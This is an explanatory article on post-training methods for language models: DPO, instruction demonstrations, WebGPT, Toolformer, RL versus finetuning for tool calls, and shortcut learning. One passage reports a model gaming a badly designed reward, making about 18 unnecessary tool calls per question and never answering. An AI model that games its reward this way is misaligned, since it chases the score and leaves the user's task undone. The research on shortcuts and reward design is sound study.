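loss = −log σ(β × log[P(better) / P₀(better)] − β × log[P(worse) / P₀(worse)])

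P is the probability that the model now gives a response, and P₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The formula is InstructGPT's reward-model loss, except that the score measures how much more likely training has made a response. At the start, both ratios P/P₀ are 1 and the penalty is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the better response ten times as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely, the penalty falls to 0.49. Talkie's training was "online", meaning the model kept writing new responses to be judged as it changed.

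On prompts held out from training, the average rating Claude gave rose from 2.0 to 3.4. A last round of demonstration finetuning then addressed the remaining minor flaws in talkie's conversation. The researchers generated chats between talkie and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and trained talkie on a selection of the better ones.

### How much of the conversation came from Claude

Claude both judged talkie's answers during training and rated the finished model, so some of the rise in its rating from 2.0 to 3.4 may reflect Claude's preferences rather than better instruction following. After preference training, the 7-billion-weight version was "speaking in listicles", a format from the modern web. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic.

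Still, DPO doesn't train talkie on text written by Claude. It only makes some of talkie's own responses more likely than others, so talkie must already have been able to produce at least the beginnings of a better answer, despite having almost no modern text in its pretraining data. But many small updates can add up. If Claude's judgments slightly favor lists every time, talkie may end up writing them constantly, even though it seldom did before.

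Levine and colleagues describe the chat model as made without modern chat transcripts or instruction-tuning data. That description fits the finetuning on old books, but the last round of finetuning used transcripts in which Claude wrote one side. Even if the researchers masked Claude's turns, its messages still determined what talkie's replies were about.

Only the version that scored 2.0 was free of this influence. Talkie therefore shows that a model can learn to converse without having read the web, but not that old books alone are enough to make it converse well. Levine and colleagues hope to use historical models as judges, which would be a better test.

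### Stricter demonstrations from 1913

Luo and colleagues kept modern language out of the responses more strictly. They pretrained TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. For the finetuning data, they used a program that rejected any response containing a word that wasn't in its historical source passage. The program allowed minor variations in spelling and grammar, and a short list of words such as "the" and "thou".

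One version trained on 1,030 examples, following LIMA's recipe. Thirty were dialogues, half of them from parliamentary debates, with the original speeches as the assistant's replies. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the thousand single-turn examples. For another version, Luo and colleagues trained their own base model to write instructions for existing responses, and 287,860 instruction-response pairs remained after a modern model filtered them. Neither version had preference training.

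They asked these models and talkie about events from before each model's cutoff. The strict score required the correct year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed score required only the additional information.

| Model | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% |
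| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% |

Talkie's strict score rose twelvefold. Most of the knowledge behind this increase probably came from pretraining, but talkie's demonstrations included encyclopedia entries, which may have taught or reinforced some of the facts. For TypewriterLM, a thousand examples raised the relaxed score as much as 288,000 did, which fits LIMA's claim that a small set can bring out what a model knows. The larger set worked better when the answer also had to include the right year.

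Following exact instructions was harder for all of these models. On 263 prompts with conditions that a program can check, talkie's chat version met 22.6% of the conditions under strict marking. The TypewriterLM version finetuned on 1,030 examples did significantly worse than talkie on all four measures Luo and colleagues used. The version finetuned on 287,860 examples differed significantly from talkie on only one. TypewriterLM is little more than half talkie's size and was pretrained on much less text, so the large set of demonstrations seems to have made up for much of its missing preference training.

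### Learning Python without having read any

Historical models can also be used to test how much examples help when pretraining contains nothing like the task. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text several Python functions in the prompt, followed by a new programming problem, and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few problems, and larger ones did slightly better, but all were far behind models trained on the web. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. For instance, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

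Reynolds and McDonell argued that examples in a prompt mainly help GPT-3 find a task it already learned in pretraining. Talkie's pretraining text contained no Python, so it had to work from the examples themselves, and its results were correspondingly modest.

An outside researcher took talkie somewhat further by finetuning it on 100,000 records of software agents at work. In each of five runs on 446 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the resulting model, *talkie-1930-coder*, solved between 16 and 23, or 4.48% on average. Because talkie's original training text predates electronic computers, nearly all of the model's skill at issuing commands and repairing modern programs must have come from the demonstrations. But there were a hundred times as many of them as in LIMA, and finetuning on that scale also served as the model's pretraining in code.

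## WebGPT and later tool-calling models: learning tools from recorded use

Talkie needed 100,000 records of agents at work to learn to issue commands, and it still solved fewer than 5% of its software problems. Talkie is an extreme case because its pretraining data contained almost no modern text, but any base model has a similar problem with tools invented after its pretraining ends. In 2021 OpenAI built a text-only web browser for GPT-3 to use when answering questions. GPT-3's pretraining data included plenty of text about searching the web, but Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) write in *WebGPT* that a model pretrained on natural language could not have used the browser, because it "does not know the format of valid commands".

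This makes tools harder for a base model than conversation or instructions. The web is full of dialogues and answered requests, so a suitable layout, or even Hewitt and colleagues' three rules, can bring out a passable response. But layout alone can't teach the model a command it has never seen. A prompt can list the commands and show examples, as the ReAct prompt does, but the model must still choose a suitable command, write it exactly and use the result to choose the next one, perhaps dozens of times.

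### A browser operated by text

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
| Clicked on link, with the link's number | Opens the page |
| Find in page, with some text | Moves to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference, if it is on the page |
| Scrolled down or Scrolled up, with 1, 2 or 3 | Moves through the page |
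| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the written answer |
| End: Nonsense, Controversial | Stops without an answer |

The wording of the commands is arbitrary. Some are in the past tense, so a reasonable guess such as "Click on link 3" would fail. The browser ignored any text that wasn't a valid command, but counted it towards the limit on actions (100 in the final tests).

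Before each command, the model received a new summary containing the question, the visible part of the page and its past actions. It had no other memory. After browsing, it received the question and its saved quotations and wrote an answer with references.

Nakano and colleagues believed that GPT-3 could already understand a web page and combine several sources into an answer. The demonstrations therefore had to teach it the commands and how to search well.

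### Six thousand recorded sessions

OpenAI hired 56 contractors, most of them with a university degree, and recorded them answering questions with the browser. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum. The contractors used a graphical version of the browser, and the software turned each click into the matching text command. They produced 6,209 sessions at about 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,550 hours of work. Five people did about half of all the contractors' work.

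OpenAI finetuned GPT-3 to predict each contractor's next command from the summary. It then had contractors compare pairs of model-written answers, and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. Ranking answers had been much less work than writing them for InstructGPT, but each WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes because the contractor had to check claims against the quoted sources.

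The team used the reward model for RL, starting from the model finetuned on demonstrations. They also used it for best-of-64, in which the finetuned model researched and answered the question 64 times and the team kept the answer the reward model scored highest.

| Comparison (largest model) | First preferred |
|---|---|
| RL against demonstrations only | 58% |
| Best-of-64 against demonstrations only | 68% |
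| Best-of-64 against the contractors' own answers | 56% |
| Best-of-64 against the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% |

Combining RL with best-of-64 gave little further benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest that RL makes a model's attempts more alike, which leaves less to choose from.

The table has no direct comparison between the demonstration-only model and the contractors it imitated, but the reward model's scale gives an estimate. On this scale, the chance of preferring one answer to another is σ(difference in score). A 68% preference is then a lead of 0.75 points and a 56% preference is a lead of 0.24, so the demonstration-only model was about 0.51 points behind the contractors. It would have won roughly 37% of comparisons with them. (People's preferences don't always add up this neatly.)

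RL's lead over the demonstration-only model would have looked larger if Nakano and colleagues had tuned that model less carefully. They used human ratings and the reward model to choose its number of training epochs and sampling temperature, and they report that this alone closed much of the gap they had originally seen between the two methods.

Finetuning also didn't make the model a reliable judge of sources. On TruthfulQA, whose questions differ from most of those in the sessions, it sometimes quoted very poor websites. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

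### What more sessions might add

Nakano and colleagues also trained models on subsets of the demonstrations to measure the effect of their number. Each doubling of the demonstrations added about 0.13 to the score the reward model gave. Since σ(0.13) is 0.53, a model trained on twice as many demonstrations would win about 53% of comparisons with one trained on the original number.

To match best-of-64 with demonstrations alone, the score would have to rise by

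ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.754

which takes 0.754 / 0.13, or about 5.8 doublings. Starting from 6,000 sessions, that is 6,000 × 2^5.8, or some 330,000. At 15 minutes each, they would take one person about 40 years of full-time work. Matching RL's 58% would take about 2.5 doublings, or 34,000 sessions.

These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, because the largest set tested had about 6,000 sessions. They are also very sensitive to the measured slope. If each doubling added 0.16, about 160,000 sessions would be enough, but if it added 0.10, over a million would be needed. The gains could also shrink as the set grows, as they did for Self-Instruct.

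The reward model's 16,000 comparisons took much less time, around 2,700 hours, though best-of-64 also requires running the model 64 times for every question.

### How errors compound

An answer from WebGPT can depend on dozens of commands, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. Suppose a model chooses the wrong action 1% of the time in situations a human demonstrator would have reached. If its mistakes have no lasting effect, it will make 0.2 mistakes on average in a 20-step task. But a wrong click may lead to a page that no demonstrator visited. The model has no examples to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations demonstrators reached.

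Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. The argument is short if the model gets every step wrong after its first mistake. With an error rate of ε and a task of T steps, the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. The model then makes T − t + 1 mistakes, counting that one. Adding up all the steps gives

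expected mistakes ≤ Σ ε × (T − t + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2 ≤ ε × T²

For an error rate of 1%, the numbers are:

| Steps | Mistakes have no lasting effect | Model never recovers | Bound (ε × T²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37 | 100 |

At 100 steps the bound is useless, since no model can make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps. It describes the worst case, and mistakes with real tools often do less harm. For example, WebGPT's browser ignored invalid commands, and the model could leave a bad page with "Back".

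Mistakes are harder to recover from with some other tools. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry questions that take two to six linked tool calls. A model may have to look up a compound's number in a database, then use that number to get its molecular weight. If the first call returns the wrong compound, the second will fail even if the model writes it correctly.

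One remedy is to collect demonstrations in the situations the model itself gets into. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon let the learner act, asked an expert what it should have done at each point, added these answers to the training data and repeated the process. They taught a program to steer in a racing game this way. Using this method for WebGPT would have required a contractor to follow the model from page to page and write the right command for each.

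RL and best-of-64 address the same problem without an expert at every step, because both use complete attempts by the model. With 64 attempts, it matters less if some go wrong early. Nakano and colleagues list this as one likely reason for best-of-64's lead, since the reward model can score each attempt after its searches have turned up something useful or failed to.

Ordinary demonstrations may also lack examples of recovery from errors. The ones used by Dariani and colleagues included only successful calls. During RL, one of their models misspelled an argument's name, read the error message and corrected the call. They argue that the model can't have learned this from the demonstrations. It may not have learned it from RL either, because the starting model had already been through general instruction training.

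### Toolformer: demonstrations without contractors

If people have to supply the demonstrations, they must record new sessions for every new tool. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion weights, write its own demonstrations of how to use five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system.

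1. For each tool, the researchers wrote a few examples of sentences with tool calls inserted, and put them in a few-shot prompt. GPT-J then suggested calls for ordinary web text, at the points where it gave a high probability to starting one.
2. A program ran the calls and collected the results.
3. The program kept a call only if seeing it with its result helped GPT-J predict the next few words.
4. The researchers finetuned GPT-J on the same web text with the surviving calls and results inserted.

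One of their examples is "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." GPT-J can insert a calculator call for 400 / 1400 before the percentage, and the calculator returns 0.29. The test in step 3 is

min(loss with no call, loss with the call but no result) − loss with the call and result ≥ threshold

The loss here covers only the next five tokens, with weights falling from 1/3 to 1/15. If the call's result raises the probability of "29", the first of those tokens, from 0.05 to 0.80 and changes nothing else, the loss on that token falls by ln(0.80 / 0.05), or 2.77. The token's weight is 1/3, so the weighted loss falls by about 0.92. The call passes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 1.0.

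The filter measures whether a call helps to predict text. Calls that do are usually useful, but not always. For example, GPT-J searched Wikipedia for "Fast train success" in the middle of a web page's slogan, and the irrelevant result still lowered the loss by 0.92.

When the finetuned model writes the arrow that comes before a result, the program pauses it, runs the tool and inserts the real result. This prevents the model from continuing to write and making up the result.

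| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Completing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

Most of the gain comes from using the tools, since it disappears when they are off. But the researchers made calls easier to start by letting Toolformer begin one whenever the opening token was among its ten most likely next tokens. Under the usual rule, where that token must be the most likely, Toolformer called a tool for 40% of the T-REx items instead of 98%, and for 8.5% of another set of questions instead of all of them. It had learned to write good calls, but often still gave ordinary text a higher probability than the token that starts one.

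The method also needs a capable base model. When Schick and colleagues tried it on smaller models from the GPT-2 family, tools other than the Wikipedia search made little difference for models with fewer than about 775 million weights. The method can also be wasteful, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

Toolformer's biggest limitation is that it can't chain tool calls. GPT-J wrote each call in the training text independently, so no example shows one tool's output becoming another's input. To say which team a footballer plays for now, a model might need to get the date from the calendar and then query another tool about that year. The researchers also allowed Toolformer only one call per question. It couldn't revise a failed search either, which they give as one reason it did worse than GPT-3 on trivia.

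### Fifteen points or less than one

Tool calls have since become more uniform. The prompt usually lists the available tools, with a description of each one and its arguments. To call one, the model writes structured text such as `{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo"}}` between special markers. A model that has learned this format can in principle call a tool it was not trained on. Developers can also download large sets of demonstrations, many of them written by models.

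Researchers disagree about whether RL works better than these demonstrations, as part of a wider dispute about which method generalises. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) reports a 15% gain for RL over demonstration finetuning. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) reports an average gain of less than one percentage point on datasets not used for training, and a loss on the training dataset.

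Both used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

The reward in *ToolRL* gives partial credit. When the right call has two arguments, a response with the right tool and argument names but one wrong value gets 2.5, a perfect response gets 4, and a response with no valid call gets −3. In a group of four with rewards of 4, 2.5, 2.5 and −3, the advantages are 0.94, 0.37, 0.37 and −1.69. The partly wrong responses have positive advantages, so training makes them more likely too.

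| | *ToolRL* (2025) | Laskar and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Four, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights | Six, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights |
| Model families | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 | Qwen3 |
| Training examples | 4,000 | About 10,000 to 56,000 |
| Tests | Three separate benchmarks | New examples from the three training datasets |
| RL's lead, same dataset | Not tested | −2.8 points |
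| RL's lead, other data | 15 points | 0.8 points |

All ten models had already been through instruction training, so neither study shows how to teach tools to a base model.

The 15% in *ToolRL* is RL's average lead over demonstration finetuning, in percentage points, across four models and three tests. Much of that lead comes from the poor results of demonstration finetuning, which beat the untrained models by only 2 points on average. The largest model's score on Bamboogle, a set of questions to answer with web search, fell from 69.6% to 30.4% after finetuning on demonstrations, whereas RL raised it to 72.0%. Without this model, the average lead drops from 15 points to 11.

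The demonstrations may be part of the problem. Each included reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, while the model trained with RL had no reasoning to copy and was scored only on its tool calls and format. Qian and colleagues show a finetuned model that had learned to write "but wait" from R1's reasoning but still chose an unsuitable tool.

Laskar and colleagues had a stronger baseline. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. On the 4-billion-weight model, they also tried finetuning all the weights:

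| Trained and tested on | Untrained | Demonstrations, all weights | Demonstrations, LoRA | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| ToolACE | 28.1% | 22.8% | 30.4% | 25.5% |
| Glaive | 45.3% | 44.1% | 47.6% | 46.1% |

On all three datasets, RL beats ordinary finetuning but loses to LoRA. Whether RL looks better therefore depends on which baseline a researcher chooses, much as it did at OpenAI in 2021.

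The average of less than one point also hides large differences. It covers 54 combinations of model, training data and test, but in 18 of these the training data was a mixture that included all three datasets. Without those 18, RL's average lead is 1.4 points. These are the results for each remaining pair of datasets, averaged over the six models:

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Demonstrations | RL |
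|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaive | xLAM | 73.7% | 64.8% | 76.5% |
| Glaive | ToolACE | 26.0% | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| xLAM | ToolACE | 26.0% | 25.8% | 28.2% |
| xLAM | Glaive | 44.1% | 42.5% | 44.4% |
| ToolACE | Glaive | 44.1% | 43.8% | 44.3% |
| ToolACE | xLAM | 73.7% | 75.3% | 62.6% |

In five of the six pairs, demonstrations from one dataset made the models slightly or clearly worse on the other, while RL made them a little better. In the sixth pair, three of the six models did far worse after RL on ToolACE, with the 4-billion-weight model falling from 76.6% to 41.4%. The cause is unclear. More than half of the ToolACE examples require no tool, which might have taught the models to use tools less, but Glaive has even more of these examples and caused no such drop.

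Laskar and colleagues' results therefore support *ToolRL*'s finding that RL usually carries over better to unfamiliar data, but they don't support a gap of 15 points. The choice of training data mattered at least as much as the method, and training on a mixture of all three datasets did nearly as well on each test as training on the matching dataset alone.

Neither comparison gives much evidence about compounding errors. Qian and colleagues split longer tasks into single steps for training and copied the earlier steps from the record, so the model never had to continue from its own mistakes. RL brought the largest model to 18% on the multi-turn part of their main benchmark, and the other three stayed below 4%.

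### RL without demonstrations of the format

RL can only reinforce responses the model already writes. If a model never produces a valid tool call and gets no partial credit, all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) devotes a chapter to this problem and advises developers to use demonstrations first.

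In *ToolRL*, the models did best without that step. They could already follow a written description of the format some of the time, and partial credit let RL learn from attempts that were only partly correct. Demonstrations were still a quick way to learn the format. With 400 demonstrations, the smallest model's score on the main benchmark rose from 19.4% to 40.2%, and with 4,000 it reached only 40.7%.

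Dariani and colleagues found more benefit from demonstrations in their chemistry experiments. The models called real tools during RL, and the final test had 200 questions.

| Correct answers | Untrained | Demonstrations only | RL only | Demonstrations, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.0% | 65.5% | 60.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.0% | 65.5% | 57.0% | 68.0% |

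This comparison somewhat favours demonstrations, because they ended with a full written answer, while the RL reward only checked the tool calls. But training on demonstrations also beat RL at choosing the right tools, by 0.3 to 9 points.

A badly chosen reward can also encourage the wrong behaviour. When Dariani and colleagues rewarded each correct call and did not penalise extra ones, the model made about 18 calls per question instead of the 3 it needed. In 97% of cases it used up its allowance without answering. Adding a penalty for unnecessary calls fixed this.

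RL failed completely in some experiments on longer tasks. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small instruction-tuned models on 300 multi-turn tasks. A model earned a positive reward only if it completed the entire task.

| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
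| Demonstrations only | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| RL only | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Demonstrations, then RL | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| RL alternating with demonstrations | 20.0% | 23.3% |

During RL, the models began to confuse the markers for tool calls with the marker that ends a turn, and fragments of tool calls appeared in ordinary replies. Eventually the smaller model wrote little except the marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the end of the turn. Finetuning on demonstrations before RL prevented this in one model but only delayed it in the other. Both models improved when Hao and colleagues alternated RL with finetuning on demonstrations of the tasks on which every attempt had failed.

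Hao and colleagues then tested the smaller model on unfamiliar tools, first in the format it had trained on and then in a different one.

| Training | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| Demonstrations only | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| RL only | 0.0% | 24.8% |

RL had ruined the model's use of one format but had neither destroyed nor improved its ability to use tools. The model finetuned on demonstrations could use unfamiliar tools in the familiar format but got nothing right in the new one, though it had managed both formats before finetuning. These results come from a single small model, and more varied demonstrations might have prevented the failure.

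## Training on wrong or stripped-down instructions

Models finetuned on one tool format can fail completely in another, which suggests that they learned the format better than the skill. Finetuning on instructions might have the same effect. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) tested this by finetuning models on wrong or stripped-down instructions and checking whether they performed worse than models finetuned on the original ones.

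Their main model was T5-large, a Google model with 770 million weights. They finetuned it on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt had a definition of the task, one or two solved examples and an input to answer.

### Label-only definitions and wrong examples

In one task, the model reads a sentence and a question about it. The correct answer under the task definition is "Yes" if the sentence explicitly answers the question and "No" otherwise. Kung and Peng cut this definition to "Label: Yes. Label: No.", which kept the allowed answers but removed their meaning. For tasks with open-ended answers, they deleted the whole definition.

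In a second experiment, they kept the definitions but made the examples wrong. One example pairs a sentence about Renee, who waited two hours at an embassy for her visa, with the question of how long it took her to get it. The correct output is "Yes", but the damaged version has "No", which is a permitted answer but wrong.

Training on damaged instructions worked nearly as well on new tasks as training on intact ones, which suggests that the training depended little on the missing information. With label-only definitions in both training and testing, T5 scored about the same as with full ones, whether it had 10 or 800 training examples per task. Wrong examples in the instructions made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task. From 200 upwards, correct examples gave slightly better results.

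Larger models' scores fell slightly more. LLaMA with 7 billion weights scored 59.2% on classification tasks with full definitions and 56.6% with only the labels.

T5's full definitions did have a small advantage on classification when the score gave credit for partly correct answers. Some of that advantage came from a task about what a number in a text refers to, where 94% of the correct answers begin with the label "REFERENCE". The definition contains that word eight times and no other label more than once. T5 answered "REFERENCE" 55% of the time with the full definition and 4% without it, but never got the rest of the answer right. Kung and Peng suspect the model was picking up the repeated word.

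Models also seem to learn well from long worked solutions that contain errors. According to *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), wrong digits and wrong final answers in the training solutions did little harm to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's performance, but inserting, deleting or shuffling whole steps did a lot of harm.

### A guesser that knows only the permitted answers

Finetuning improved T5 greatly, even when the instructions were damaged. To find out why, Kung and Peng compared it with a program that ignores the input and picks at random from the permitted answers. They scored classification tasks by exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

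| | Permitted answers | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| T5 before finetuning | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5 after one example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random guesser | 100% | 42.6% |

Finetuning raised the score by 30 points, and a guesser that knows only the format scores about the same.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a test has 100 film reviews, half of them positive, and accepts only the answers "positive" and "negative". The score is

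exact match = share of permitted answers × share of those that are right

| Model | Permitted answers | Right among these | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 26% | 50% | 13% |
| Has learned the format only | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Has learned the format and the task | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The second model scores almost four times as high as the first, but it is no better at judging reviews. Before finetuning, the model mostly continued the review or wrote something like "I liked it", and every such response counted as wrong.

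Dividing T5's real scores in the same way shows that about 47% of its permitted answers were right before finetuning (12.8 / 27) and about 44% afterwards (43 / 97). The comparison is rough, because the untuned model may have managed the format mainly on easier tasks. One example for each of 756 tasks evidently taught T5 to write a permitted answer but not to choose the right one. With 200 examples per task it reached 52%, so longer training did teach it more.

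Poor answer formatting can also hide a model's skill. T0, the BigScience model, scored 34.0% on these tasks, which is worse than guessing, but only 65% of its answers were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those labels, it scored 51.3%. A finetuned T5 that had scored ten points higher than T0 without the restriction scored 47.1% with it.

### When one cue can replace another

Guessing explains only part of what finetuning did. It helps in classification, where there may be just two or three possible answers, but open-ended tasks have no list of answers to guess from. Finetuning raised LLaMA's ROUGE-L score on open-ended tasks from 14.3 to 45.8 even without definitions. Learning to write short answers and stop could explain some of that gain, but probably not all of it.

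Each experiment also left the model another way to work out the task. Prompts with label-only definitions still had correct examples, and prompts with wrong examples still had full definitions. The results therefore show that the models could do without one cue when they had the other, but they don't show that the models ignored both.

The version of T5 trained on wrong examples could still learn from examples in a prompt. When Kung and Peng put wrong examples in the test prompts, every version of T5 did worse, including that one. The largest losses were on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where a solved example shows what kind of relation to look for.

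Response tuning, which leaves out the instructions, also produced models that answered requests, probably because base models can already match responses to requests. Kung and Peng acknowledge that pretraining may supply some understanding of instructions. So when damaging the training instructions does no harm, there are two opposite explanations. The model may be guessing within the format, or it may have known how to follow instructions before finetuning. Guessing can explain T5's score after one example per task, but not LLaMA's 56.6%, which is 14 points higher than the guesser's score.

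Alpaca, a LLaMA model finetuned on machine-written instructions, also seemed to use the definitions. Without training on this collection, it scored 44.4 on open-ended tasks with full definitions and 34.8 when Kung and Peng removed the definitions.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tried milder damage on newer base models with 7 to 72 billion weights. They shuffled, deleted, replaced or misspelled words in the training instructions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before any finetuning, 65.8% after training on clean instructions, and 66.0% after training only on damaged ones. The test prompts included five solved examples. Since finetuning made almost no difference to these scores, they can't show whether the instructions mattered.

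### Simple directives and newer models

Recent instruction-tuned models can still fail to follow very simple instructions. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, asked 20 of them, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, to answer MMLU questions with only the label of the correct option. They labelled the same four options with letters, numbers or Roman numerals, then removed the instruction and then the text of the options.

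| Labels | Average accuracy | Change without the instruction | Accuracy without option text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 42.2% | −5.7 points | 13.9% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 63.1% | −1.9 points | 23.3% |
| I, II, III, IV | 32.6% | −10.8 points | 13.0% |

The last two columns leave out the three largest models. Random guessing would score 25%. Microsoft's smaller Phi-3 model scored 64.4% with number labels and 0.03% with letter labels, a drop that can't be due to missing knowledge. Lim and Lim accepted only the bare label, so their scores measure both knowledge and formatting. On a harder version of the test, the models gave a permitted label 99% of the time for numbers and only 51% for letters. Several replied with numbers when asked for letters.

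Many of these models can produce the right answer but don't put it in the requested form, whereas T5 learned to produce permitted answers without learning the tasks. Adding three solved examples to the prompt brought no statistically significant improvement.

The test without option text is less convincing, because nobody can pick the correct option from four blanks, and a model that points this out gets no credit. Lim and Lim reason that a model that follows the instruction should pick a label at random and score about 25%. They also compressed the models to 4-bit precision, which may have made some of them worse. Finetuning doesn't seem to be the only source of the preference for numbers, because five base models had a similar problem.

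Other evidence does point to finetuning. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven instruction-tuned models to answer ordinary questions under restrictions such as avoiding commas, bullet points or the word "the". The models mostly obeyed, but GPT-4o rated their answers 17% to 48% less comprehensive. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B's answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297. Base models showed no consistent loss.

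The finetuned models could write full answers under these restrictions. When the researchers had three of them answer freely and then rewrite the answer without commas or "the", the rewrites kept 59% to 96% of the original length. Finetuning seems to have tied thorough answers to a particular layout, so a model asked to avoid that layout also leaves out content.

Frontier models still make mistakes of this kind, though fewer. *MultiVerse* (2026) adds instructions about behaviour to tool-use tasks that a reference model could already solve. The tested models, including GPT-6 Astra, most often broke instructions about the content and format of responses, when to ask for clarification and which procedures to follow. For some tasks, annotators kept adding instructions until the reference model failed, so failures should be less common in ordinary use.

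### Shortcuts planted in the training data

Researchers can study shortcuts more directly by putting them into the data on purpose. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, finetuned OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using one sentence pattern for facts about countries, another for facts about artistic genres, and so on. Both of these patterns meant only that two things were related.

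After finetuning, the 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern from another subject. With key words replaced by their opposites, it still completed 93% in the usual pattern. Random words in the same grammatical pattern lowered the score to 13%, so the words had some effect.

The shortcut also occurs with ordinary training data. On a sentiment test, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% when the prompt used the usual template with some words replaced by synonyms, and 48% when it used a template from another subject. Shaib and colleagues also give the example of a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as a question about where Paris is.

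Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared how three training methods cope with planted shortcuts. These were demonstration finetuning, DPO (the method used for talkie) and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. They trained three Llama models on nine datasets, each with the misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The table gives the average accuracy on normal test questions for five of the datasets, first at 10% and then at 90%:

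| Planted pattern | Demonstrations | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Reading: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Reading: answers come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
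| Reading: the correct response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

The harm depends on whether the shortcut conflicts with the right answer. Learning to include an unnecessary "the" does no harm, because the solution can still be correct. But a model that learns to always reply "no answer" gets every answerable question wrong, and demonstration finetuning lost 36 points in that case. Demonstration finetuning did better than the other methods on the remaining reading tests and worse on mathematics.

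The comparison between methods is hard to interpret, though. All three models had already been trained on instructions, and Shuieh and colleagues report no scores from before the experiment or after training on clean data. Demonstration finetuning also used a learning rate four to seven times higher than the other methods, so it may have changed the models more regardless of the data.

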